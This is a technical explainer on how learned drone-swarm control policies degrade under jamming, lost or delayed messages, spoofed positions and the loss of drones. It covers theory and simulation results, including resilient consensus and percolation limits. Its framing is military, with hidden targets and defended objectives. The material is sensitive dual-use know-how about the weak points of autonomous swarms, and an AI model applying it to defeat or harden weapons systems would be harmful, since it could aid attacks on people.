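# How learned drone swarm policies fail under jamming, lost communication, false signals and losses

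## How a learned swarm policy depends on links, positions and teammates

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that work together on one task without a pilot steering each one. Software aboard each drone determines where it flies next. This software can be a rule-based controller, which is a hand-written coordination algorithm that, for example, moves each drone towards a goal and away from its neighbours. It can instead be a learned swarm policy, which is a neural network trained by trial and error, usually in simulation, to map what one drone observes to its next action as part of a team.

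This trial and error is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Engineers place several simulated drones in a task, let them act, and reward the outcome of their joint actions. Over millions of simulated steps, an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that tended to precede a high reward more likely. The resulting network is fitted to how often messages arrived in the simulator, how accurate positions were, and how many teammates were in the air. A difference between those conditions and the ones in which the policy is used is called a distribution shift.

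Opponents can cause such shifts on purpose. Jamming is radio interference that stops a receiver from recovering a wanted signal. Spoofing sends a receiver false signals that it accepts as real, such as imitation satellite-navigation signals that give a drone the wrong position. Attrition is the loss of swarm members during a mission to gunfire, a collision or an empty battery.

### One decision in a five-drone search

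Suppose five small drones are looking for a vehicle whose driver wants to stay hidden. This example is invented and simpler than any real system. Ten times a second, the computer aboard drone 3 collects data from the drone's own sensors, including its speed, heading, battery level and anything in the camera image that resembles a vehicle. It adds an estimate of drone 3's position, which comes mostly from satellite navigation. Then it adds the latest radio messages from drones 1, 2, 4 and 5, each with the sender's position, velocity and detections. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues, 2026) describes similar information as typical of what robots share.

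All of this becomes one list of numbers, with a fixed slot for each item. The network combines the list with a memory of earlier steps and scores each action open to the drone: turn left, turn right, hold course, or descend for a closer look. Suppose a turn north scores highest because Drone 2 has reported from the southern sector and, in training, teams that spread out found the vehicle more often than teams that bunched together.

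Unless engineers add a separate check, nothing in this cycle tests whether the numbers are accurate. The network returns an action for any list it receives, and does so just as quickly when the list is corrupted.

| Disturbance | Where it enters drone 3's decision | What the network then works with |
|---|---|---|
| Missing message | Drone 2's slot in the list | Zeros, or the last value received, depending on the software |
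| Late message | Drone 2's slot in the list | A position that was right when drone 2 sent it; at 15 metres a second, a two-second delay makes it 30 metres wrong |
| False message | Drone 2's slot in the list | A plausible but untrue value, such as a detection where there is no vehicle |
| Wrong position | Drone 3's estimate of its own position | True messages from teammates, measured against the wrong place |
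| Missing teammate | Drone 2's slot, and the search itself | An empty slot, and a southern sector that no drone covers |
| Unfamiliar opponent | The vehicle's reaction to the drones | Accurate inputs, but a driver who does not behave like the simulated one |

A drone with a wrong position passes the error to its teammates. Drone 3 broadcasts its position to the other four, so if its receiver is spoofed, all four also receive a false position for it.

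An empty slot is ambiguous too, because it can mean that drone 2 is out of range, that someone is jamming the link, or that drone 2 has crashed. The southern sector needs a new searcher only if drone 2 has crashed. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out the same problem in their simulated battles, where a unit cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one.

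### The decision process in symbols

Researchers usually write such a task down as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralized" means that each drone chooses its own action, and "partially observable" that no drone sees the whole situation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition, which in slightly simplified notation is a tuple ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. For the search team:

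- I is the set of agents, here the five drones.
- S is the set of states. A state s holds the true positions of all the drones and the vehicle.
- A is the set of joint actions, with one action per drone in each.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation after a given action and new state.
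- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Drone i never receives s. It has only its history hᵢ, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action given that history. Training looks for the five policies that together maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ].

Searching exhaustively for those five policies is infeasible. Even in a toy version with two possible observations, two actions and three time steps, Amato's formula gives each drone 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, so five drones have 128⁵ combinations, about 34 billion. Real tasks are vastly larger, so training never samples most of the possible histories. It may well miss those in which three teammates fall silent within a minute.

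Each disturbance can also be expressed in this notation as a change to O, I or T. Lost, late or false messages and wrong positions change O. Losing a drone changes I and therefore T, since four drones now do the work of five. An unfamiliar opponent changes only T. The policies πᵢ stay as they were trained, and there is separate theory on how much of their performance can survive such changes.

To represent radio links, Kafadar and colleagues use a variant of the model that adds a matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that drone i receives drone j's observation at each step. Each drone acts on the whole team's observations if every entry is 1, and only on its own if the off-diagonal entries are all 0. Jamming lowers the off-diagonal entries, but the matrix doesn't include the radio physics that determines by how much.

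### Training together, flying apart

Most current methods follow a scheme called centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm can use everything in the simulator, including the true state and every drone's observations. In flight, each network acts only on what its own drone receives. Amato says nobody seems to have defined the scheme formally, and he includes in it any use of training information that is unavailable during execution.

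In its pure form, the scheme needs no radio link in flight. A swarm policy that takes in teammates' messages, like the one aboard drone 3, depends on a link again and can lose it. Joint training has a drawback even without messages. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that it couples the agents' behaviour closely, so when coordination partly fails, the agents meet interaction patterns that were rare in training and performance can drop severely. Drone 3 turned north because drones like it had learned to rely on drone 2 to cover the south.

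QMIX, a method by Rashid and colleagues, trains each drone's network to output a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for every action. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the five chosen actions into one estimate Q of the team's future reward, and the algorithm adjusts all the networks until Q matches the rewards that the team collects. The mixing network's weights depend on the true state and can never be negative, which guarantees ∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0, meaning that a higher value for one drone's action never lowers the team's estimate. Each drone can therefore maximize Q by taking its own highest-valued action, without communicating with the others, and the mixing network is not needed after training. Because of this constraint, QMIX cannot exactly represent tasks where one drone's best action depends on what another does at the same moment, as when two drones must pick different sectors.

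MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimization, trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor controls the drone in flight by assigning probabilities to actions. The critic, used only during training, estimates the expected reward from information about the whole team. The algorithm makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probability far from 1, which keeps one lucky batch of trials from changing the policy drastically. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, let identical agents share one set of weights. Five identical drones then carry the same network, and presumably the same weaknesses. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience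 in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that sharing often lowered performance both with and without disturbances, although a follow-up analysis favoured it for teams of identical agents.

### The degradation curve

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of a disturbance. It starts at nominal performance, which is performance without any disturbance. From there, the curve can stay flat over the range tested, fall gradually in rough proportion to severity, or stay near its starting height until some threshold and then drop suddenly. Operators would plan very differently for a swarm that loses a little performance with each lost link than for one that fails suddenly.

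Kafadar and colleagues' results nearly provide an example of each. They trained small teams of simulated agents with perfect links, then let messages fail at random. When a message was missing, a second network, the predictor, filled the gap with an estimate based on earlier observations. The table gives average returns with an existing predictor called MARO. Returns closer to zero are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

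| Task | All messages arrive | One in five arrives | None arrives | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerListener, 2 agents | −27.2 | −26.6 | −27.0 | Flat |
| SimpleSpreadXY-4, 4 agents | −834.4 | −981.7 | −1264.4 | Nearest to gradual |
| HearSee, 2 agents | −24.4 | −35.9 | −102.6 | Sudden |

In HearSee, one agent observes the target but not its own position, while the other observes the agents' positions but not the target. About 85% of the total performance loss occurs as the share of messages delivered falls from one in five to none. In SimpleSpreadXY-4, about 66% of the loss occurs over the same range, so its decline is not very gradual either.

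The flat curve can mean that a team performs well without messages, or that its policy made little use of them. A listener that cannot see its target should perform worse when the speaker goes silent, and the returns alone do not explain why this listener did not.

A policy's score under nominal conditions doesn't show how far its performance will fall as conditions worsen. HearSee illustrates this unusually clearly because Kafadar and colleagues ran it with two predictors. With perfect links, the predictors had no gaps to fill, and the two versions scored −24.4 and −24.3. With no messages at all, the version with MARO fell to −102.6, while the version with the new predictor fell only to −37.5.

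Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic lights and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. Policies with higher nominal scores also tended to hold up better under mild disturbance, but the association weakened as the disturbance grew, so nominal scores are least informative about the severe disturbances that matter most under attack. Robustness to one type of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another, and robustness to small errors in every agent was a poor predictor of robustness to a large error in one. Each row of the disturbance table above therefore needs its own curve. None of the 13 disturbances was a cut radio link, so the study applies to jamming only by analogy.

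### Two test worlds and what they leave out

Much of the simulation evidence comes from two environments that have little to do with aircraft. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. In Rashid and colleagues' setup, each unit in one army of up to 27 acts on its own local observations, while the game's scripted tactics control the opposing army. A unit receives the distance, relative position, health and type of every living unit within a fixed sight range, and nothing about units beyond it. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out. The score is the win rate, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

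By 2021, nominal scores on SMAC were near the maximum on most maps. Yu and colleagues' better MAPPO variant had a median win rate above 96% on 18 of 23 maps that year. A high score does not necessarily show that a policy uses its observations. *SMACv2* (2022) tested policies that received only a unit's identity number and the time step. They did worse overall than policies with normal inputs, but still performed well on a range of maps. A policy that ignores its observations would have a flat degradation curve under any disturbance to them, so the curve could not be used to predict how a drone that needs its observations would perform.

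The SMACv2 benchmark addressed this problem by randomizing starting positions and unit types. Even in SMACv2, *AgentMixer* (2024) found that policies with a partial view did about as well as a MAPPO baseline with the full state. Amato calls the original SMAC nearly fully observable. These findings are older, but they concern the test more than the algorithms, and researchers still use StarCraft battles. Lee and colleagues, for example, illustrate their 2026 method with one. If a policy tolerates lost information in SMAC, that is weak evidence that it would do so in a swarm that depends on shared information.

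The Multi-Agent Particle Environment has cruder graphics but is better suited to studying links. Its agents are discs that slide across a flat plane towards landmarks. In Kafadar and colleagues' version, each disc has a mass of one kilogram, loses a quarter of its speed every 0.1-second step, and bounces softly off the others. Researchers can write tasks for it, such as HearSee, in which no agent has enough information to complete the task alone.

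Neither environment simulates radio links. Standard SMAC has no messages, and Kafadar and colleagues drop messages at random in their tests, regardless of terrain or a jammer's position. They list persistent losses, like those from sustained jamming, as an open problem. Both environments also leave out realistic flight. SMAC units move in four compass directions, and particle agents have inertia and drag but no altitude, wind or rotors. The quadrotor simulator in Li and colleagues' study is closer to real flight, since policies trained in it can transfer to physical drones with the same dynamics.

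The third gap is the lack of sensor error. A SMAC unit gets exact values for everything within its sight range, and SMACv2 did not change that. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) introduced another version, MessySMAC, largely to add randomness to the observations. None of these environments has a satellite receiver to spoof, so an experimenter who wants a false position has to edit the agent's input by hand and choose the size of the error.

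## What theory predicts when conditions leave the training range

Mathematical proofs can predict some effects of a disturbance on a swarm without simulation. For learned policies, they mostly give an upper limit on how much performance could drop when conditions change. For some rule-based controllers, they also show how long a delay, or how many members sending false information, the swarm can tolerate.

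### How much a small shift can cost

For a given situation and joint action, the total variation distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between each possible next state's probability in training and in use. If drones never crashed in the simulator, but in use the team loses one with probability 0.01 at every step and nothing else changes, d is 0.01.

The value of a state is the discounted reward that the team expects to collect from then on. If each step's reward lies between 0 and R, no value exceeds R/(1 − γ), the sum of the series R + γR + γ²R + …. A standard result, the simulation lemma, bounds how much a fixed policy's value can change when the transition probabilities change by at most d. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work on exploration from 2002 and give the usual proof, which runs as follows.

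1. In training and in use alike, the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
2. Subtracting one value from the other cancels the reward now. What remains is that the next states have different probabilities and that each of them has a different value.
3. The change in probabilities moves at most a share d, at worst from a next state worth R/(1 − γ) to one worth nothing. After discounting, that costs at most γdR/(1 − γ).
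4. Let Δ be the largest gap in value between training and use in any state. The change in the next states' values then adds at most γΔ.

So Δ ≤ γdR/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γdR/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, d = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.0099/0.0001 = 99, while no policy can collect more than 100. Under this formula, a 1% shift removes almost all of the guarantee.

Much of that pessimism comes from the proof, whose recursion counts another 1% of the probability as lost at every step without limit, reaching 200% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states overlap after t steps. The overlap is at least (1 − d)ᵗ, which for d = 0.01 is 13% after 200 steps. When the rewards don't change, their bound is R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − d)), and they prove that no smaller bound holds in general. The table gives both bounds for γ = 0.99 and R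 = 1, as points lost out of a possible 100.

| Shift per step, d | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

After a 1% shift, a policy that collected the full 100 in training is therefore still guaranteed about 50, while one that collected 45 is guaranteed nothing.

Lobel and Parr's proof includes a case that reaches the bound exactly. It has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In training, the agent always stays in the rewarding state. In use, it leaves that state with probability d at each step and never returns. A drone that makes ten decisions a second, with a 1% chance of crashing permanently at each one, lasts ten seconds on average. A 1% chance per decision is therefore not a small disturbance, and losing half the value is unsurprising.

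The bound must hold for every policy and every shift of size d, including this fatal case. A real swarm could lose far less. If the unfamiliar 1% only ever puts the team in a state worth one point less than the usual one, the same calculation gives a loss of about 1 point in 100. The theory shows that a good training score alone guarantees little once conditions change.

Where the shift occurs also matters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a form of the lemma that weights the error in each state by how often the policy visits it. A 20% shift in a part of the search area where the team spends 5% of its discounted time then counts the same as a 1% shift everywhere.

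Lobel and Parr show that the ceiling on a policy's distance from the best policy for the new conditions is twice the ceiling on its loss relative to its own training score. In the 1% example, the first ceiling is 99.5 out of 100, so the theory does not rule out that retraining would recover nearly everything.

### The same bound for lost and late messages

The simulation lemma concerns transitions, while jamming changes what the drones observe. The lemma still applies if the "state" includes everything each drone has received so far, because a lost message then changes the next state. Five drones that all send to one another have 20 one-way links. If every message arrived in training and each now fails independently 1% of the time, all 20 arrive in about 82% of steps (0.99²⁰). That makes d about 0.18 and raises Lobel and Parr's bound to about 95 out of 100. The bound is this high because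 it covers the case where every missing message is as bad as a crash.

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, avoid that assumption for late messages by measuring the change in what the receiving drone does. They compare its action probabilities given the late message with those given a timely one. The difference is an information gap G, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With rewards between −R and R, they prove that the return lost to delay is at most

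2R/(1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ√(Gₜ/2)],

where the expectation runs over missions with timely messages. If lateness never alters the drone's choices, the bound is zero. A policy that had learned to ignore its teammates would satisfy that condition trivially.

The formula is still loose over long missions. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns range from −100 to 100, so no loss can exceed 200. The bound already reaches 200 if √(G/2) is 0.01 at every step, which means the action probabilities differ by at most 1% in total variation. The formula therefore gives no guarantee here either unless the change in behaviour is tiny.

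### Delay margins in rule-based coordination

Many rule-based controllers are short equations, and an engineer can work out from the equation where coordination breaks down. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, review a family of such rules, the consensus algorithms, with which the members of a network agree on a number such as a common speed. In the basic version, drone i changes its value xᵢ at the rate

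dxᵢ/dt = Σ(xⱼ − xᵢ),

summed over the neighbours j that it hears. All the gains are 1 here, meaning that a difference of one unit from one neighbour produces a correction of one unit per second. If links work in both directions and connect the whole network, every value converges to the average of the starting values.

For the group as a whole, the rule is dx/dt = −Lx. L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. Its second-smallest eigenvalue determines how fast the group agrees, and its largest, λmax, determines how much delay it tolerates. If all the drones compare values that are τ seconds old, their own included, they still reach agreement as long as

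τ < π/(2λmax),

a limit that Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004) derived in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*.

This happens because the correction comes too late. Disagreement in the group splits into independent patterns, one for each eigenvector of L, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ follows dy/dt = −λy(t − τ). With no delay, the pattern dies away. As τ grows, it first becomes a steady oscillation at λτ = π/2, when the correction lags by a quarter of a cycle. At longer delays, the oscillation grows. The pattern with the largest λ reaches this threshold at the shortest delay, so it sets the delay limit for the whole group.

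For ten drones linked all to all, λmax is 10 and the delay limit is π/20, or about 0.16 seconds. If the same ten form a ring in which each communicates with only two neighbours, λmax is 4 and the limit rises to 0.39 seconds. Agreement takes about 26 times as long, however, because the second-smallest eigenvalue falls from 10 to 0.38. Halving all the gains instead would double the delay limit and halve the speed of agreement.

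This controller fails suddenly as delay increases. It reaches agreement with a delay of 0.15 seconds and fails at 0.17, but the operator knows the limit in advance. That exact limit applies to an idealized drone that can change its value instantly, with a delay that is constant and equal on all links. Physical drones have inertia, so they need a longer equation and have a different limit. A learned swarm policy has no short equation, so engineers have to look for its limit by testing one delay after another.

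### Redundancy against lying members

Plain averaging has no protection against a faulty or hijacked drone that sends false values. If one drone holds its value constant, all the others converge to that value. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a modified rule called W-MSR. The designer first chooses F, the number of drones sending false values that the swarm should tolerate. At each step, a drone discards the F largest received values above its own and the F smallest below it. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the remaining values with its own. A drone can apply this rule without identifying which drones are sending false values.

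This filter also discards values from honest members, so the network needs spare links. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing five members. Yet if one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and F is 2, no member ever changes its value, even when all of them are honest, because each discards the two values it receives from the other group.

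The property that matters is what LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. How much of it the rule needs depends on the threat model:

- With up to F lying members in the whole network, each broadcasting the same value to all its neighbours, the rule works if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For any two separate groups, either all members of one group must have F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 members across both groups must have that many outside their own. One well-placed member is not enough, because it may be the one that lies.
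- With up to F lying members in each neighbourhood, and possibly many more overall, (2F + 1)-robustness is sufficient. LeBlanc and colleagues construct 2F-robust networks in which the rule fails.
- If up to F members can also tell different neighbours different things, the honest members must form an (F + 1)-robust network among themselves.

Ten drones linked all to all can therefore tolerate four that broadcast false values, but only three that send different values to different neighbours. A drone that broadcasts can do less harm because all its neighbours receive the same value. In any network that meets the first condition, each drone receives values from at least 2F others.

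Jamming reduces the same redundancy. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that cutting up to k incoming links at every member lowers r by at most k. If each of the ten drones loses two of its nine incoming links, the guarantee covers two lying members instead of four. Brief interruptions are less serious, because the members still reach agreement if the network regains the required robustness at regular intervals. In their simulation of 14 members with one liar, nine out of ten steps had about half the links down. The honest members still agreed, but took longer. Under plain averaging, the liar pulled them outside the range of their starting values.

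Even when the conditions hold, the theory guarantees only that the honest members agree on some value between their lowest and highest starting values, and a lying member can still influence which one. It is also hard to check whether a large network meets the conditions. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient test and had to compare every pair of groups, of which there are 28,501 for ten drones and about 4 × 10²³ for fifty. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) found missing steps in the proof and imprecise wording in the main theorem, and produced a version that a computer can check. Learned policies can have a related guarantee, based on a majority among messages, but it covers only the choice of action at one step, not agreement across the swarm.

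### When losses break the network apart

No consensus rule can work between drones that have no communication path, direct or relayed. Whether attrition leaves such a path is a problem in percolation theory, which studies when random local links form a large connected network. The standard model places a very large number of drones at random over a flat area and links any two within radio range. Whether a large connected network forms then depends only on the mean number of neighbours per drone.

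*Continuum percolation with steps in the square or the disc* (Balister, Bollobás and Walters, 2005) placed the critical mean number of neighbours between 4.508 and 4.515 with 99.99% confidence. *Continuum Percolation Thresholds in Two Dimensions* (Mertens and Moore, 2012) simulated overlapping discs and found a critical density of 1.128087, measured as total disc area per unit of ground area. Two discs overlap when their centres are within two radii of each other, so the centres of a disc's neighbours lie in a circle with four times its area. The critical density therefore corresponds to a mean of 4.512 neighbours, which is within the earlier range.

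Above this threshold, one connected piece contains a fixed share of all the drones, however large the swarm. The other pieces are tiny. *On the first and second largest components* (2022) proves that the second-largest grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of members, and that the same pattern holds when individual links also fail at random. Below the threshold, the swarm splits into many small pieces.

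Random losses lower the mean number of neighbours in proportion. A swarm that starts with a mean of 6 and loses a share q of its members is left with 6(1 − q), which falls below 4.512 once q exceeds 24.8%, so the swarm breaks up after losing about a quarter of its drones. Single drones lose contact much earlier. In this model, the chance of a drone having no neighbours is e⁻⁶ at a mean of 6, or about 1 in 400, so a swarm of a thousand would have two or three isolated members before any losses.

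The figure of 4.5 is a poor guide for small swarms. Five drones that can all hear one another are fully connected, yet each has only 4 neighbours. In somewhat larger swarms, the change from connected to fragmented is still gradual. Mertens and Moore found that the width of this transition shrinks in inverse proportion to the 3/4 power of the area's side length, which makes it five or six times as broad for 20 drones as for 2,000 at the same density. Drones at the edge of a small swarm also have fewer neighbours, an effect that Mertens and Moore removed from their simulations by joining opposite sides of the area. For a team of 20, the theory supports only the claim that each loss makes fragmentation more likely.

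Targeted losses violate the other assumption, that every drone is equally likely to be lost. If two clusters of ten drones communicate only through one relay drone, losing that drone, less than 5% of the swarm, disconnects them. The model also fixes drone positions, so it does not account for surviving drones that may move to close a gap.

### Altered observations and the missing best policy

When an opponent can falsify what the drones observe, there may be no best policy to train. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which every agent has its own adversary. The adversary knows the true state and shows its agent a false one from a permitted set, such as all positions within a certain sensor error. The adversaries choose the false states that lower the team's return the most. These false states affect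 the world only through the actions that the agents take in response.

In a Dec-POMDP, by contrast, the observation probabilities O are fixed. Han and colleagues show that their game reduces to a Dec-POMDP if the adversaries commit to one way of falsifying observations. Normally, the adversaries adapt to whatever policy the team adopts. A most harmful set of adversaries always exists for any given team policy, but there may be no team policy that does best against its own most harmful adversaries in every state.

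In a simple invented example, a vehicle is either north or south of a drone. The drone gets one look and one move, and scores 1 for going the right way. The adversary can make either position look like the other.

| Drone's policy | Worst-case score, vehicle north | Worst-case score, vehicle south |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Always go north | 1 | 0 |
| Always go south | 0 | 1 |
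| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy can score 1 in both columns, which an optimal policy in the usual sense would do. The drone would have to go north every time in one case and south every time in the other, but it sees the same thing in both.

Han and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium may not exist, for a similar reason. In such an equilibrium, no agent could do better from any state by changing only its own policy, even when it plans for the worst its adversary can do. An equilibrium exists for each state taken separately, but the equilibria for different states can conflict when the agents can't tell which state they are in. The theorems show only that these solutions do not always exist, and some games still have them. For example, Han and colleagues cite work showing that an equilibrium exists when the false observations correspond one to one with the true states, so that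 they still contain all the information about the state.

Their alternative, which they call a robust agent policy, maximizes the average worst-case value, weighted by how likely the mission is to start in each state, instead of being optimal in every state. Such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite, and finding it is a max–min problem like those that worst-case training tries to solve. If the vehicle in the example is north 70% of the time, the robust agent policy is to always go north, which scores 0.7 on average but zero whenever the vehicle is south. Someone therefore has to choose the weights, and a policy that is robust for one set of starting conditions may be a bad choice for another.

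Two features of the model limit how directly this applies to a swarm. The adversaries know the complete true state and can deceive every agent at once, which is far more than a jammer or spoofer on the ground could normally do. The agents also act only on what they see at that moment, whereas a drone with memory could notice that its position had jumped farther than its speed allows. The proof also shows only that the policy exists, not how to find it, and training may settle on a much worse one.

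### From bounds to actual losses

None of these results gives the size of the loss for an actual trained policy. In Kafadar and colleagues' experiments, one version of the HearSee team lost far more than the other when no messages arrived. A formula that uses only the discount, the range of rewards and the change in the links gives both versions the same upper limit on the loss, so the difference had to be found by experiment.

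## Simulation tests with lost and delayed messages

The HearSee team whose performance fell far more without messages used the standard predictor, MARO, to fill in missing information, while the other used a new one, Value-Aware MARO. Kafadar and colleagues compared the two predictors on five tasks with two to four agents. On two of the tasks, the choice of predictor hardly mattered because the team performed just as well when every message was lost.

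### How a predictor replaces a missing message

Both predictors learn while every link works. At each training step, the predictor receives the observations of the whole team and tries to forecast how each of them will change by the next step. In use, every agent runs its own copy and repeats the same procedure:

1. The predictor adds its forecast change to the team's previous observations, which gives an estimate of the current ones.
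2. The agent checks which messages have arrived.
3. True values fill the slots of the messages that arrived, and estimates fill the rest.
4. The policy chooses an action from the completed list, with no indication of which entries are estimates.
5. The completed list becomes the starting point for the next forecast.

An error in one forecast therefore carries over into the next until a real message replaces the forecast. When one message in five gets through, a real message arrives every five steps on average, or every half second in these simulations. When none gets through, errors can build up for the whole run. This is probably why most of HearSee's loss occurred between those two settings.

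MARO's predictor learns equally from everything that happens in training, including the random moves agents make while exploring. Value-Aware MARO gives more weight to moments when an action turned out better than the critic's estimate. The weight is 1 plus the advantage, which is the difference between the outcome and that estimate, with any negative total set to zero. Three moments with advantages of 1, 0 and −1 get weights of 2, 1 and 0, so the last one has no effect on the predictor. This weighting is meant to make the predictor most accurate about what follows good actions, because a trained team will mostly repeat them.

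The table gives average returns, with standard deviations for the runs without messages. As before, returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | What an agent cannot observe itself | All messages | None, MARO | None, Value-Aware MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee, 2 agents | Its own position, or the target | −24.4 | −102.6 ± 26.9 | −37.5 ± 2.9 |
| SimpleSpreadXY-2, 2 agents | One of the two map coordinates | −153.8 | −213.8 ± 20.6 | −188.9 ± 2.6 |
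| SimpleSpreadXY-4, 4 agents | One of the two map coordinates | −834.4 | −1264.4 ± 19.9 | −1133.6 ± 9.3 |
| SpreadBlindfold, 3 agents | Its teammates | −423.4 | −422.0 ± 3.9 | −424.6 ± 2.9 |
| SpeakerListener, 2 agents | The target, for the listener | −27.2 | −27.0 ± 3.5 | −27.4 ± 0.9 |

A message matters if it changes which action is best and the agent can't get the information another way. In HearSee and the two XY tasks, agents lack part of the information they need to steer, and some of it changes with every move. In SpreadBlindfold, each agent knows its own state and lacks only its teammates' positions. If the three agents learned in training to go to different places by habit, they would rarely need those positions. This is a guess, and it does not explain the SpeakerListener result. Comparison with a team trained without messages would show how much the speaker contributed, but the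 experiments did not include one.

Kafadar and colleagues report that the new predictor improved returns by more than 20% on average and cut their variance by 64.7%, though the second figure is a reduction in standard deviation. Both figures match averages over the top three tasks in the table, covering the cases where one message in five arrives and where none do. HearSee accounts for most of the improvement in returns, which averages about 8% without it.

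Two details of the set-up complicate the comparison. The new predictor was trained on batches of 10 and the old one on batches of 32, so the weighting was not the only difference between them. Also, unlike the policies for SimpleSpreadXY-4 and SpreadBlindfold, the HearSee policy had no memory of its own and relied entirely on the predictor for information about earlier events, so a policy with memory might have lost less performance.

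*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the original MARO. In its experiments, link quality varied at random during training, from no messages getting through to all of them. MARO generally did better than policies that had memory and had trained with missing messages but had no predictor, even when those policies were also told which entries were valid. In some settings, another method did better than MARO.

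### Twenty-five drones that succeed more often with fewer links

In message dropout, the simulator deletes some messages at random during training, so the policy cannot come to depend on all of them. This method needs no second network. Kafadar and colleagues cite a 2019 version by Kim, Cho and Sung, and newer work still uses the idea.

*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) tests it on 25 simulated drones that cross a map to a defended objective. The paper is a single-author company preprint, and every quantity in the scenario is invented. A mission succeeds if at least eight drones (30% of the original 25, rounded up) are at the objective at the same time. In the dropout version, the simulator deletes each link independently at every step, with a probability that rises from 0 to 60% over the first 200 of 600 training updates. Jiang then tested the finished policies at four fixed loss rates, and ran the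 learned policies a second time with five new random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Controller | No loss | 25% loss | 50% loss | 75% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain MAPPO, first run | 27 ± 29 | 23 ± 31 | 28 ± 28 | 35 ± 25 |
| Plain MAPPO, second run | 36 ± 43 | 34 ± 40 | 36 ± 37 | 44 ± 37 |
| MAPPO with dropout, first run | 35 ± 31 | 40 ± 30 | 50 ± 29 | 62 ± 27 |
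| MAPPO with dropout, second run | 71 ± 31 | 71 ± 27 | 79 ± 17 | 89 ± 15 |

The policies do better with fewer links, which suggests a weakness when links are good rather than a benefit from losing them. Extra messages cannot hurt a policy that makes the best use of them, because it could always ignore them. A policy that succeeds in 62% of missions with three quarters of its links down could therefore, in principle, have done at least as well with all of them up.

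Some of the rise may be chance. With five seeds and a standard deviation of about 30 points, each average in the first run is uncertain by roughly 13 points. The averages also rose in the second run, which makes the direction more credible, but the size of the rise is less certain. With no link loss, the dropout policy succeeded in 35% of missions in one run and 71% in the other, though only the seeds had changed. That gap is larger than the effect of link loss in either run.

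Relaying probably made the communication losses less severe than they sound. In Jiang's simulator, a drone receives data within a single step from every teammate it can reach, through any number of intermediate drones. If all 25 drones were within range of one another, each would have 24 links. Deleting 75% of the links at random would leave each drone with six on average, and the network would still connect all the drones more than 97% of the time. A swarm spread across the map has fewer links, so it would split into separate groups at lower loss rates. Relaying can explain why success does not fall, but it does not explain why success rises.

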